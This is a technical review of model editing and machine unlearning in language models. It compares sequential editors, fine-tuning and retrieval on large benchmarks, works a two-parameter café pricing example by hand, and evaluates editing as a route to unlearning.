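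Researchers long regarded fine-tuning as a poor method for model editing. In their experiments, they usually trained the model on one edit until it gave the new answer, then moved to the next without revisiting earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, compared this with ordinary training, which passes over the whole set of edits several times. They applied 1,000 edits from zsRE to Llama-3-8B and scored the answers that the edited models generated without teacher forcing.

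Repeated passes raised the reliability of one form of fine-tuning, FT-M, from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent, and that of another, AdaLoRA, from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. Two other forms stayed near zero with or without repeated passes, one because it trained only on the last token of each answer and the other because it could change too few parameters.

To see what had gone wrong, Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 edits into five groups of 200. When FT-M finished each edit before starting the next, the final model got 96 per cent of the last group right but only 51 per cent of the first. Later edits had overwritten earlier ones, an example of catastrophic forgetting. When FT-M made repeated passes through the edits instead, all five groups reached at least 97 per cent.

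Repeated passes only partly protected the model's other abilities. Its average score on five general tests was about 57 per cent before editing. It fell to 28 per cent when FT-M finished each edit before starting the next, and to 39 per cent with repeated passes. Averaging the gradient over several edits before each step recovered much of the loss. The final version, LocFT-BF, also trains only a small part of the network, which for Llama-3-8B is a single matrix in layer 22. After 3,000 zsRE edits, that model gave 99 per cent of the new answers and scored 57.0 per cent on the general tests. It succeeded on 76 per cent of reworded questions.

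These results depend on keeping all the earlier edits and training on them again. For edits that arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to the collection and fine-tuning again. This removes the second condition of continual learning, limited access to past data, at least for the corrections themselves. Their method therefore does not solve the problem of overwriting for a developer who can see each correction only once.

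How much that matters depends on the application. A hundred thousand short questions and answers take little storage, and Yang and colleagues argue that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one in practice. But training time grows with the collection. In the test with 3,000 edits, training Llama-3-8B took about 0.27 seconds per edit, and at that rate a run over 100,000 edits would take seven and a half hours. Few developers would start such a run for each new complaint, so most would have to apply corrections in batches. Someone who has asked a company to erase a false statement about them may also object if the company keeps the statement in a file of corrections.

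Jung and colleagues take a middle course. For each new edit, their method also trains on three earlier ones from a replay memory. It then removes the part of the gradient that points along directions important for past edits:

G̃ = G(I − BBᵀ)

G is the gradient for a weight matrix, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. If the only protected direction is the first coordinate, the formula sets the first column of the gradient to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike EWC's penalty, this prevents any movement in the protected directions. After Llama-3.1-8B received the full series of edits from a test of multi-step questions, it generated 83 per cent of the new answers correctly, compared with 60 per cent when edited with AlphaEdit. The method also trains on pairs of better and worse answers, which may account for some of the difference.

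### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Most editing tests use a few thousand facts, many of them false. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a much larger test built from real changes. Its 506,035 question-answer pairs, in eight consecutive groups, come from differences between successive versions of Wikidata from February to July 2024. They cover facts as varied as the continent on which Krasnodar lies and the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám. Many of the facts were old but newly added to Wikidata, so models could answer some of the questions before any update.

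On Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of the established editors ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in an added memory, declined more slowly, but after 10,000 updates it was no better than the unedited model.

Thede and colleagues compared these editors with two more general approaches, retrieval and continual fine-tuning. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A program stores every question and answer, finds the two stored questions most similar to a new one, and adds them and their answers to the prompt. For continual fine-tuning, they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices. In one version, they blended the weights after each of the eight groups, three parts old to one part new, much as sequential patching does.

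The table gives average accuracy over the eight groups for Llama-3-8b, in per cent.

| Method | Updated facts | Reworded questions | Two facts combined | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 56.3 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning with blending | 64.8 | 59.8 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

Retrieval did far better on the updated facts, as expected, since its memory contained the exact questions and answers. It roughly doubled the time the model took to process a question, whereas fine-tuning added almost nothing. For a service that answers millions of questions a day, the extra processing may cost more than training.

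Retrieval also showed a kind of forgetting: its accuracy on reworded questions about older facts fell as the memory grew, because more of the stored questions looked similar. It hardly helped with questions that combined two facts. Such a question leaves out the fact in the middle, so a search for similar questions has little to match. The program found both facts for only 10 per cent of these questions, and even then the model often failed to combine them.

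Blending gave up some plasticity for stability. It lagged behind plain fine-tuning at first but overtook it after about 100,000 updates. It was also less fragile. On Mistral-7b, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the updated facts from 49 to 29 per cent, while fine-tuning with blending raised it to 62 per cent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of blending or of LoRA over editing, because the fine-tuned models trained ten times on each group of at least 26,000 pairs. This gave fine-tuning the advantage of repeated passes that Yang and colleagues later identified. Still, a developer with tens of thousands of corrections can normally group them the same way.

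### How earlier edits can make later ones easier

Some newer editors survive long series without storing past edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that two of them, RLEdit and UltraEdit, share a step that they call lifelong normalisation. Like MEND, these editors begin with the gradient for one layer, which they split into the layer's input u and the gradient δ with respect to its output. They then standardise each component of these vectors using all the edits so far. For δ, the formula is:

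δ̃ = (δ − m) / σ

Here m is the running mean of δ and σ its running standard deviation. When a batch of n edits arrives and brings the total to N, the program updates the mean:

m_new = m_old + (n/N)(δ̄ − m_old)

δ̄ is the mean of the new batch. If m was 2 after 900 edits and a batch of 100 has a mean of 4, the new value is 2.2. The standard deviation has a similar formula, so the editor has to keep only a few totals and no earlier questions or answers.

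From the standardised vectors, the editor computes a change D to the weight matrix by ridge regression, which balances two aims:

minimise ‖DU − V‖² + λ‖D‖²

The columns of U are the layer's inputs for the batch, and V contains the output changes specified by the standardised gradients. The second term keeps the change small.

The mean matters because the gradients of different edits have something in common. For example, they may all push the model towards short factual answers. Suppose each of 10,000 edits moves the weights by a distance of 1, and a tenth of that lies in a direction common to all of them. The common parts add up to a distance of 1,000. If the remaining parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 100. Subtracting the mean removes the common part, so the edits disturb one another less and the model drifts much more slowly. Dividing by σ keeps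 unusually large gradients from dominating.

Smaller changes to the model also keep the gradients for the next edits similar to the earlier ones, so the running mean stays accurate. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why early edits can help later ones. They ran the second half of a long series of edits with and without the first half, and the later edits succeeded more often with it. Their method, StableEdit, therefore begins with a few practice edits to get good estimates.

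They prove that, under certain assumptions, the updates stay bounded in size and those for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular. They don't prove that updates for related edits, such as a second correction of the same capital, become nearly perpendicular. They also assume that all the edits come from the same distribution, whereas work on continual learning usually assumes that the distribution changes. The method tolerates some mismatch. When Ma and colleagues used medical facts for the practice edits before a series on other subjects, scores changed by only 0.43 points on average.

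Removing the normalisation from StableEdit cut its success rate on Mistral-7B from 79 to 39 per cent across 20,000 WikiBigEdit facts. The unedited model also scored 39 per cent, and editing left accuracy on unrelated facts unchanged, so StableEdit without normalisation seems to have made changes too small to have any effect. Other methods without normalisation failed because their changes kept growing.

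With normalisation, StableEdit edited 500,000 WikiBigEdit facts into Llama-3-8B, taking about a tenth of a second per edit. The model then answered 72 per cent of the edited questions and 67 per cent of the reworded ones correctly. Both scores are somewhat higher than those for fine-tuning with blending on the same benchmark, although the two experiments used different versions of the model and averaged their results differently. The conclusion that editors fail at this scale therefore no longer holds for all of them.

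### How many edits a model survives

Published limits range from fewer than 50 edits to the two million that Ma and colleagues tried in their longest series. Much of the difference is due to the method. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to a Llama 3 model with MEMIT, in rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then collapsed almost completely. The paper links the collapse to the way the edits gradually rotated a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend heavily.

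*BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most earlier methods fail badly beyond 5,000 edits. It adds a constraint that keeps new updates from changing the results for earlier edits. With this constraint, all the methods it tested still worked after 10,000 edits.

Methods that leave the original weights alone can handle more edits, provided they find the right stored edit. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) kept GRACE's lookup table but compared the directions of the internal vectors instead of the distances between them. It also moved each new vector slightly towards similar stored ones before the comparison, which helps match a reworded question to the right entry. After 50,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, its reliability, generality and locality were all above 89 per cent. AlphaEdit's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000.

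The same editing method can work on one model and severely damage another. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method with 1,000 edits each. In three of them, the edited model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After editing with MEMIT, a Mistral model was reduced to guessing but a Qwen model still scored 60.5 per cent, while AlphaEdit reduced the Qwen model to guessing. In all five combinations, every edit succeeded and locality looked normal, so the damage did not show up in the usual editing scores.

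The apparent limit on the number of edits also depends on how they are scored. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 90 per cent for UltraEdit after 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues, who let the model generate its own answers, found 35 per cent after only 3,000. Teacher forcing probably explains much of the gap. Jung and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE at 88 per cent with teacher forcing and 54 per cent without.

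The two groups also disagree about UltraEdit's side effects. Yang and colleagues saw general abilities decline sharply beyond 20,000 edits, whereas Ma and colleagues found them largely intact at 30,000. Ma's group tested only language understanding, while Yang's tests included translation and school mathematics, which may be easier to damage. LocFT-BF has the strongest result by the stricter tests. After 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B, the model gave the new answer to 99.8 per cent of the original questions and 57.6 per cent of reworded ones, and its average on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

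Vision-language models seem to break down after far fewer edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy had dropped sharply by 50 edits with every method tested. At 250 edits, accuracy with two of the methods was nearly zero on both Qwen3-VL models. GRACE and a version of WISE looked steadier only because they left unrelated answers unchanged, even as their edits increasingly failed.

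The paper also compared how well the first and last quarters of the edits had survived in the final model. With methods that changed the existing weights, the recent edits had survived much better than the early ones, which is a sign of forgetting. With WISE, early and recent edits did about equally badly, which suggests that the stored edits were interfering with one another. Replaying old edits might reduce the forgetting, but with WISE the recent edits need improvement just as much as the early ones.

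## One mislabelled record corrected by each method

A model with two parameters is small enough to correct by hand. Suppose a café's till predicts the total of an order from the number of coffees, x₁, and the number of teas, x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The parameters w₁ and w₂ are the model's prices for a coffee and a tea, in euros. Both drinks really cost 1 euro. The training data consist of four receipts:

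- one coffee, (1, 0), with a total of 1
- one tea, (0, 1), with a total of 1
- another tea, (0, 1), with a total of 1
- one coffee and one tea, (1, 1), with a total of 7, where 2 is right

Training by least squares finds the prices with the smallest sum of squared errors. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = 8

w₁ + 3w₂ = 9

The solution is w = (3, 2), so the model outputs 5 for the pair. Its prices for single drinks are also too high, although the receipts for those are accurate. No receipt has a total of 5. The output is a compromise, 60 per cent of the way from the 2 that the three good receipts imply to the 7 on the bad one.

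### Two edits that both give 2

An editor receives the model, the input (1, 1) and the desired output 2. To succeed, it has to cut the two prices by 3 euros in total. Any cuts a for coffee and b for tea with a + b = 3 will do.

One editor makes the smallest possible change to the weights, so it minimises a² + b². It cuts both prices by 1.5, which gives w = (1.5, 0.5). The pair now costs 2, but the coffee price is 50 cents too high and the tea price is 50 cents too low.

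Another editor changes the outputs on the training inputs as little as possible. It minimises a² + 2b² + (a + b)², with b² counted twice because tea has two receipts. The last term is always 9, and the rest is smallest at a = 2 and b = 1. This gives w = (1, 1), which is right for every order.

In matrix form, a weight change d disturbs the training outputs by dᵀCd, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs, here [[2, 1], [1, 3]]. The change that moves the output for x from f to a target t with the least disturbance is:

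d = (t − f) · C⁻¹x / (xᵀC⁻¹x)

Substituting C⁻¹x = (0.4, 0.2) and xᵀC⁻¹x = 0.6 gives d = (−2, −1). The formula is ROME's, applied to a memory that returns a single number.

The request fixes one output, but the model has two weights, so many settings of the weights satisfy it and the measure of disturbance determines which one is chosen. The second edit uses C, which contains information about the training data. Moving least-squares weights by d raises the sum of squared errors by exactly dᵀCd, so the second edit also fits the four receipts better than any other weights that output 2 for the pair. The bad receipt adds 25 to the sum for all such weights, so only the three good receipts affect which weights fit best. The editor has no access to their labels, but the old weights and C together contain enough information to find the best fit.

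This works only if C describes the right data. For ROME, Meng and colleagues had to estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. If a sample of café orders contained two coffees for every tea, the editor would minimise 2a² + b² instead, and would set the price of coffee to 2 and the price of tea to 0.

Neither edit is strictly local, because neither keeps both old outputs, 3 for a coffee and 2 for a tea. The output for the pair is always the sum of those two, so no edit to these weights can change it and keep both. The better edit changes the price of coffee more than the worse one does, but it is better because the old price was wrong.

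### Deletion, duplicates and a true exception

Deleting the bad receipt and retraining also gives (1, 1). A Newton step reaches the same weights without retraining. For half the squared error, the bad receipt's gradient at the old weights is (5 − 7) · (1, 1) = (−2, −2). Dividing this by the curvature of the three remaining receipts, [[1, 0], [0, 2]], gives (−2, −1), the same change as in the second edit.

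*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) shows that this Newton step reproduces retraining exactly in any linear regression of this kind. The influence function, which uses the curvature of all four receipts, reaches only (2.2, 1.6) and an output of 3.8.

Suppose the till recorded the bad receipt twice. Least squares then gives (3.5, 2.25) and an output of 5.75. Deleting one copy leaves the original four receipts, so the model returns to (3, 2) and still outputs 5. The deletion is perfect, but it lowers the output by only 0.75, which the customer who complained would hardly notice. Deleting the second copy lowers the output by 3, four times as much.

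The goal of behaviour removal is the model without either copy, (1, 1), even if somebody has found only one. The other copy is easy to spot in a list of five receipts but would be much harder to find among millions.

The second edit doesn't need this search. It again gives (1, 1) when applied to the model with two bad receipts, with C recalculated to include both. The two receipts have the same input, so once the edit sets the output for that input, both errors are constant.

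Editing and deletion agree here only because the desired output, 2, is what the good receipts imply. Suppose instead that the café charges an extra euro for a tray when someone orders both drinks, so the right total is 3. Deletion still gives (1, 1) and an output of 2, since no remaining receipt includes the tray charge. The second edit gives (5/3, 4/3), which is right for the pair but too high for either drink alone.

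Correcting the label to 3 and retraining gives a third result, (1.4, 1.2), with an output of 2.6. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the reference for model editing could be a model trained on the correct facts from the start. Here, that model would fail the reliability test because least squares balances the exception against the other receipts.

### Ascending past the answer

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the bad receipt, (f − 7)²/2, where f is the model's output. With a step size of 0.25, each step multiplies the distance between the output and 7 by 1.5. The output starts at 5 and moves to 4, 2.5 and then 0.25, so the third step overshoots the right answer, 2. A fourth step gives −3.125, which is further from 2 than the original output was.

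Nothing in the loss marks 2 as a stopping point. Sinitsin and colleagues' gradient editor does have a target, and it stops when it meets the constraint. Gradient descent on (f − 2)²/2 with the same step size gives values of 5, 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375 for f, which approach 2 without passing it.

Gradient ascent would give the wrong prices even if it stopped at the right time. The gradient always points along the input (1, 1), so both prices fall equally. Stopping at an output of 2 gives prices of (1.5, 0.5), the same as the smallest weight change. The loss on the bad receipt is then 12.5, the same as after retraining, so the two models can't be distinguished by that loss alone.

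Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found the same difficulty in image classifiers. They compared 100 classifiers after unlearning with 100 retrained ones, and most settings of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Some runs seemed to forget ten random photographs. But to find those runs, a developer would have to choose the step size and stopping time by comparing the results with retrained models, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

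A common remedy is to keep training on the good records during the ascent, by minimising their loss minus ρ times the loss on the bad record. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary retraining, and any positive ρ overshoots that result. In the café, the output for the pair is 1.12 at ρ = 0.1, −0.14 at ρ = 0.2 and −13 at ρ = 0.5. From ρ = 2/3 onwards there is no minimum. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail derive the general formula for this gap, which is larger when the deleted records are more distinctive relative to the remaining data.

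Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) report a more favourable result for ascent in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They prove that one step of the right size closely approximates retraining for linear models and two-layer networks with high-dimensional data. Records with many dimensions often have little in common, so raising the loss on one may hardly affect the rest. The café's pair overlaps with both of the other orders, so the direction of the step matters as well as its size.

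### Why a patch and a penalty can give the same weights

To patch the model, a developer would fine-tune it on a sample of correct receipts for all three kinds of order, which gives weights of (1, 1), and then blend the old and new weights. Halfway between them, the weights are (2, 1.5) and the output for the pair is 3.5. Every error has halved, but no order has the right total. Under PAINT, the developer would take the full step to the fine-tuned weights here, because they are better on every kind of order.

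The sample matters as much as the blending. Fine-tuning on the corrected pair alone would end at (1.5, 0.5), because gradient descent on a squared error converges to the solution closest to its starting point.

A continual learning method would instead train on the new answer and penalise disturbance to the old outputs. With w₀ for the old weights, it minimises:

(f − 2)² + λ(w − w₀)ᵀC(w − w₀)

With λ = 0.6 the result is again (2, 1.5). To see why, let c be the amount by which the output for the pair falls. The least disturbance that achieves this is c²/0.6, where 0.6 is xᵀC⁻¹x from the editing formula. The method therefore minimises (3 − c)² + λc²/0.6, and the solution is:

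c = 3α, where α = 0.6 / (0.6 + λ)

As λ falls from a very large value towards zero, the weights move in a straight line from (3, 2) to the second edit, (1, 1). Patching gives weights on the same line, because its fine-tuned weights in this example are also (1, 1). Each λ therefore corresponds to one α, and λ = 0.6 corresponds to α = 0.5.

The results no longer match if the penalty uses another matrix. With a plain penalty on the squared weight change, the weights approach (1.5, 0.5) as λ shrinks. The original version of elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), keeps only the diagonal of its importance matrix, here (2, 3), so the weights approach (1.2, 0.8). If the developer calculated the importances from the three good receipts alone, the off-diagonal entries would be zero, because those receipts never combine the two drinks. The diagonal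 would then be (1, 2), and the weights would again approach (1, 1).

For any λ above zero, the output stays above 2. An editor may accept this if the shortfall is small. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that MEMIT relaxes ROME's constraint in this way, by minimising the squared error plus λ times the disturbance. When both methods made 1,000 single edits to one layer, their combined scores were 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama-2-7b. A soft objective can evidently give results very close to those of a hard one if λ is small enough.

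In theory, the choice of matrix can matter a great deal. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a series of linear regression tasks with the same true parameters. With the right matrix, training with the penalty gives an error of the same order as training on all the data at once. With a plain penalty, the error can be arbitrarily many times larger when one task is informative about one parameter and the next task about another. In practice, the difference is often smaller. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites several experiments in which plain penalties did about as well as weighted ones.

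Results from deep networks are mixed too. Ilharco and colleagues compared blending with elastic weight consolidation on a version of CLIP whose training data are public, because calculating the penalty's importances requires those data. The penalty gave slightly better trade-offs on handwritten digits and satellite images, and blending did better on photographs of scenes. Sinitsin and colleagues added the penalty to their best gradient editor for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. This reduced the average shift in test error from 1.77 to 1.24 percentage points, but also reduced the share of successful edits from 100 to 98.1 per cent.

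### The constraints side by side

The table compares the five problems and gives the strongest guarantee usual for each. Most methods for large networks offer only test results.

| Problem | Information supplied | What should change | What must stay the same | Reference model | Access to training data | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model editing | An input and its new output | That output and the rest of the edit scope | Every output outside the scope | The old model with new answers inside the scope | Often none, but many methods need a sample of other inputs | Tests; for some methods, a proof for listed inputs |
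| Data deletion | The records to remove | Whatever retraining without them would change | Whatever retraining would leave alone | A model retrained without those records | The forget set, and usually the retain set or a summary of it | Exact or (ε, δ) for some training methods; otherwise tests |
| Behaviour removal | Some examples of the behaviour | The behaviour on all inputs, including new ones | Other abilities | A model retrained without any example of the behaviour, if such a set exists | The known examples, and usually some other data | Tests on new examples |
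| Patching | A labelled sample of a weak task | Average accuracy on that task | Average accuracy on supported tasks | A specialised model for the weak task and the old model for the others | New task data and held-out data for supported tasks | Average accuracy on held-out data |
| Continual learning | A stream of new data | Performance on the new data | Performance on earlier data | A model trained on all the data so far | The new data, with a small memory or summary of the old | Average performance; error bounds for some linear models |

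In the café, the person making the correction could meet any of these requirements by looking at four receipts. With a large model, lack of access to data may rule out even an accurate method. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) studies deletion for developers who can't use the full retain set because of its size or privacy constraints. Without the full set, they can't calculate the exact curvature that made the Newton step work.

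### Where the linear model misleads

The café model has fewer parameters than receipts, so it has only one best set of weights. Deep networks often have enough parameters to fit every training record, including the bad ones. We can imitate this by adding a third input that equals 1 only on the bad receipt, such as a code for that customer. The weights (1, 1, 5) now fit all four receipts exactly. The model gives the right price for single drinks and outputs 7 for the bad receipt.

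Every error is zero, so every gradient is zero. Gradient ascent, the Newton step and further training on the three good receipts therefore all leave the weights unchanged. The model fits the retained data perfectly but still reproduces the bad label. Retraining from zero weights on the good receipts would instead give (1, 1, 0), because none of them would move the third weight.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) therefore defines the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data. Its method searches for changes that, to a first approximation, keep the outputs on those data the same. In the café example, only the third weight can change, and its simplest value is zero.

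The extra parameter also makes an exception easier to fit. If the tray really costs a euro, an edit can set the weights to (1, 1, 1) and give the right total for that customer's pair and the right prices for single drinks. So the two-parameter model exaggerates the conflict between a rule and an exception. This fits with *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), which reports that larger networks do better on tests of performance after unlearning. But the edit is less general, because the customer code would not help if someone else ordered the same pair.

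Influence estimates also have a different meaning in deep networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. The mismatch had two main causes besides training that stops short of a minimum. The estimate starts from the trained model, whereas retraining starts from scratch, and the estimate includes a term that keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

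The estimates did give a good approximation of the effect of removing a record while keeping the other predictions close to the trained model's. This resembles editing with a soft penalty more than data deletion. The estimates may still be useful for finding mislabelled records, as Bae and colleagues point out, but they do not show what a retrained model would do.

In a newer study of language models, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence estimates picked out those sentences. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also warn that estimates for single records can miss the effect of a group, as happens with the duplicated receipt.

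The café model also comes out the same every time it is retrained, unlike a deep network. For deep networks, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that removing one record has a real effect, but one so small compared with the random differences between training runs that it takes many runs to detect. A single retrained network is therefore a much less reliable standard than (1, 1) is here.

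In linear regression the Newton step is exact and combining ascent with continued training is not, but even this ranking can reverse in a neural network. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail tried both methods on a small network for handwritten digits, where the task was to delete all images of one digit. On the deleted images, the root-mean-square difference from the retrained network's output scores was 0.73 for the Newton step and 0.04 for the combined method. The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the retrained network was also produced by continuing to train the original network, not by training from scratch. The researchers also set ρ separately for each forget set, low enough to keep the training stable.

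## Using editing methods for unlearning

In the café, an edit and a deletion gave the same prices because the good receipts already implied the answer that the editor supplied. People who ask a developer to remove information usually don't supply a new answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest using a refusal, such as "I don't know", as the new answer. If this works, developers could make a model forget by using model editors, many of which are fast and don't need the original training data.

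### The argument

Li and colleagues start from two conditions on the new model f′. The old model is f, and y is the answer to be forgotten. For editing, the condition is:

f′(x) = y* for every listed question x, and f′(x) = f(x) for all others

For unlearning, it is:

f′(x) ≠ y for every listed question x, and f′(x) = f(x) for all others

Any new answer y* other than y satisfies both conditions, so every successful edit of this kind counts as unlearning. Li and colleagues use a refusal as y* because a model that has forgotten a fact should behave as it does with facts it never learnt. They note that chat models generally learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about such facts.

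The usual formula for unlearning in language models has a place for this new answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give it as:

minimise (average loss on y_f over the forget set) + λ · (average loss on y over the retain set)

Here y_f is the answer that the model should give after unlearning. If y_f is "I don't know", the first term is the loss that a gradient-based editor would minimise. Liu and colleagues list refusals among the possible choices of y_f. Another choice is a generic substitute, as when researchers made a model forget the Harry Potter books by replacing words such as "Quidditch" with invented ones such as "Skyball". Liu and colleagues warn that such substitutes are hard to distinguish from hallucinations, and that a model trained to refuse may also refuse questions it should still answer.

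### Is a refusal what deletion would produce?

The conclusion follows from the two conditions, so the dispute is about whether the second condition describes unlearning. For example, a model retrained without the 50 outdated quiz questions might still output "Malabo". Editing the original model to answer "I don't know" would then satisfy Li and colleagues' condition but take it further from the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues argue that if the remaining data contain the information, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it.

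The requirement to leave all other answers unchanged doesn't suit data deletion either, since deleting the only sphynx photograph should change the answers for other sphynxes. Li and colleagues also write that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining on the remaining data, so their paper contains two standards that can conflict.

A model trained without the relevant data would also probably not refuse. DeepSeek-V3, for example, guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may invent answers, and regard this as an expected result of removing information. A refusal may well be better for users than an invented answer, but choosing refusal is a decision about how the model should behave.

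Liu and colleagues see much in common between editing and unlearning. Both need a scope, both can begin by locating the relevant weights, and an edit can erase information. But they argue that unlearning should not create a new link between a question and an answer, as editing the model to give a refusal does. They also think unlearning requires deeper changes than storing corrections in a separate memory, as some editors do. GRACE, for instance, leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing its lookup table would bring the old answers back.

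Yoon and colleagues similarly object that editing in general overwrites behaviour without removing the influence of the data. Information that a model has only learnt to suppress can often be recovered.

However, Yoon and colleagues agree that hiding information is often enough if the harm comes from users seeing it. The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen probably had no training record to delete, so a reliable refusal might have been one of the better remedies. Whether editing methods can produce reliable refusals has to be tested by experiment.

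### AlphaEdit and WISE

Li and colleagues got their best editing results with AlphaEdit and WISE, two methods from 2024 designed for long series of edits.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) builds on ROME and MEMIT, which protect stored values only on average. It multiplies the change D to the weight matrix W by a projection matrix P:

Ŵ = W + DP, where DPK ≈ 0

The columns of K are the stored keys, and P removes any part of the change that would affect their values. For example, if every stored key is a multiple of (1, 0), only the second weight can change. The memory can still return a new value for the key (1, 1), because that key also uses the second weight. In a real model, ordinary text uses almost every direction to some extent, so the method treats the least used directions as if they were unused.

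*WISE* (2024) reports that editing methods can hardly achieve reliability, generality and locality together over a long series of edits. It therefore stores edits in a side memory, a copy of part of one layer, and leaves the main weights unchanged. For each input, the program selects either the main weights or the side memory. WISE also spreads the edits over different parts of the side memory and then merges them.

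### Forty facts and twenty contract questions

Li and colleagues compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods, mainly on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. One dataset had 217 questions about real authors and other facts that the models had learnt in their main training. The other, PISTOL, had 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, and they fine-tuned the models on it until every answer matched the dataset's. They then tried to make the models forget 40 of the real facts or 20 of the contract answers.

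The main measure was word overlap, the share of words in the right answer that also appear in the model's output. If the right answer is "Ciudad de la Paz" and the model outputs "It is La Paz", the overlap is 0.5. Overlap should be low for forgotten items and high for retained ones. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Real facts: forgotten | Real facts: retained | Contracts: forgotten | Contracts: retained |
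|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference-based method | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Before unlearning, the overlap was 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

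On the real facts, gradient ascent achieved perfect forgetting by destroying the model, so it is important to measure performance on retained items too. Li and colleagues subtract the overlap on forgotten items from 1 and add the overlap on retained ones. The ideal score is 2, and a model that outputs nonsense or has forgotten nothing scores about 1. On the real facts, AlphaEdit scored 1.61, WISE 1.48 and the best unlearning method, gradient difference, 1.32.

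Among the methods that left the model usable, AlphaEdit's forgetting also held up best on reworded questions. Its overlap on forgotten facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46.

AlphaEdit's lead depended on the number of facts and the model. With 80 facts to forget, it scored 1.64, compared with 1.60 for gradient difference. On Mistral-7B with 40 facts, gradient difference scored 1.52, ahead of AlphaEdit at 1.40 and WISE at 1.08. AlphaEdit led again on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but the overlap on the facts it was supposed to remove was still 0.52.

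Li and colleagues also report three measures based on the model's token probabilities. One, described as the probability of the right answer, is hard to interpret. On the real facts, it was 0.82 after MEMIT, which had reduced the overlap to almost nothing, but only 0.35 after AlphaEdit. The appendix defines it for an answer generated by the model, so it may partly measure the probability that a broken model assigns to its own nonsensical output.

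### Why the ranking changed on the contracts

On Llama-2-7B, the preference-based method had the best combined score on the contracts, 1.68, compared with 1.20 for AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues suggest that models store knowledge from their main training and from fine-tuning differently, and that editors are better suited to knowledge from the main training. They do not test this directly, and their experiment allows other explanations.

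The methods had different information. Li and colleagues call the preference-based method direct preference optimisation (DPO), which normally trains on pairs of better and worse answers. But their formula for it contains only the loss on refusals and the loss on retained data. The method that beat the editors therefore trained the model to refuse, while also training it on the contract answers it had to keep. AlphaEdit had no access to those answers. It uses a sample of other text to estimate which directions to protect, and that sample is unlikely to contain invented contracts.

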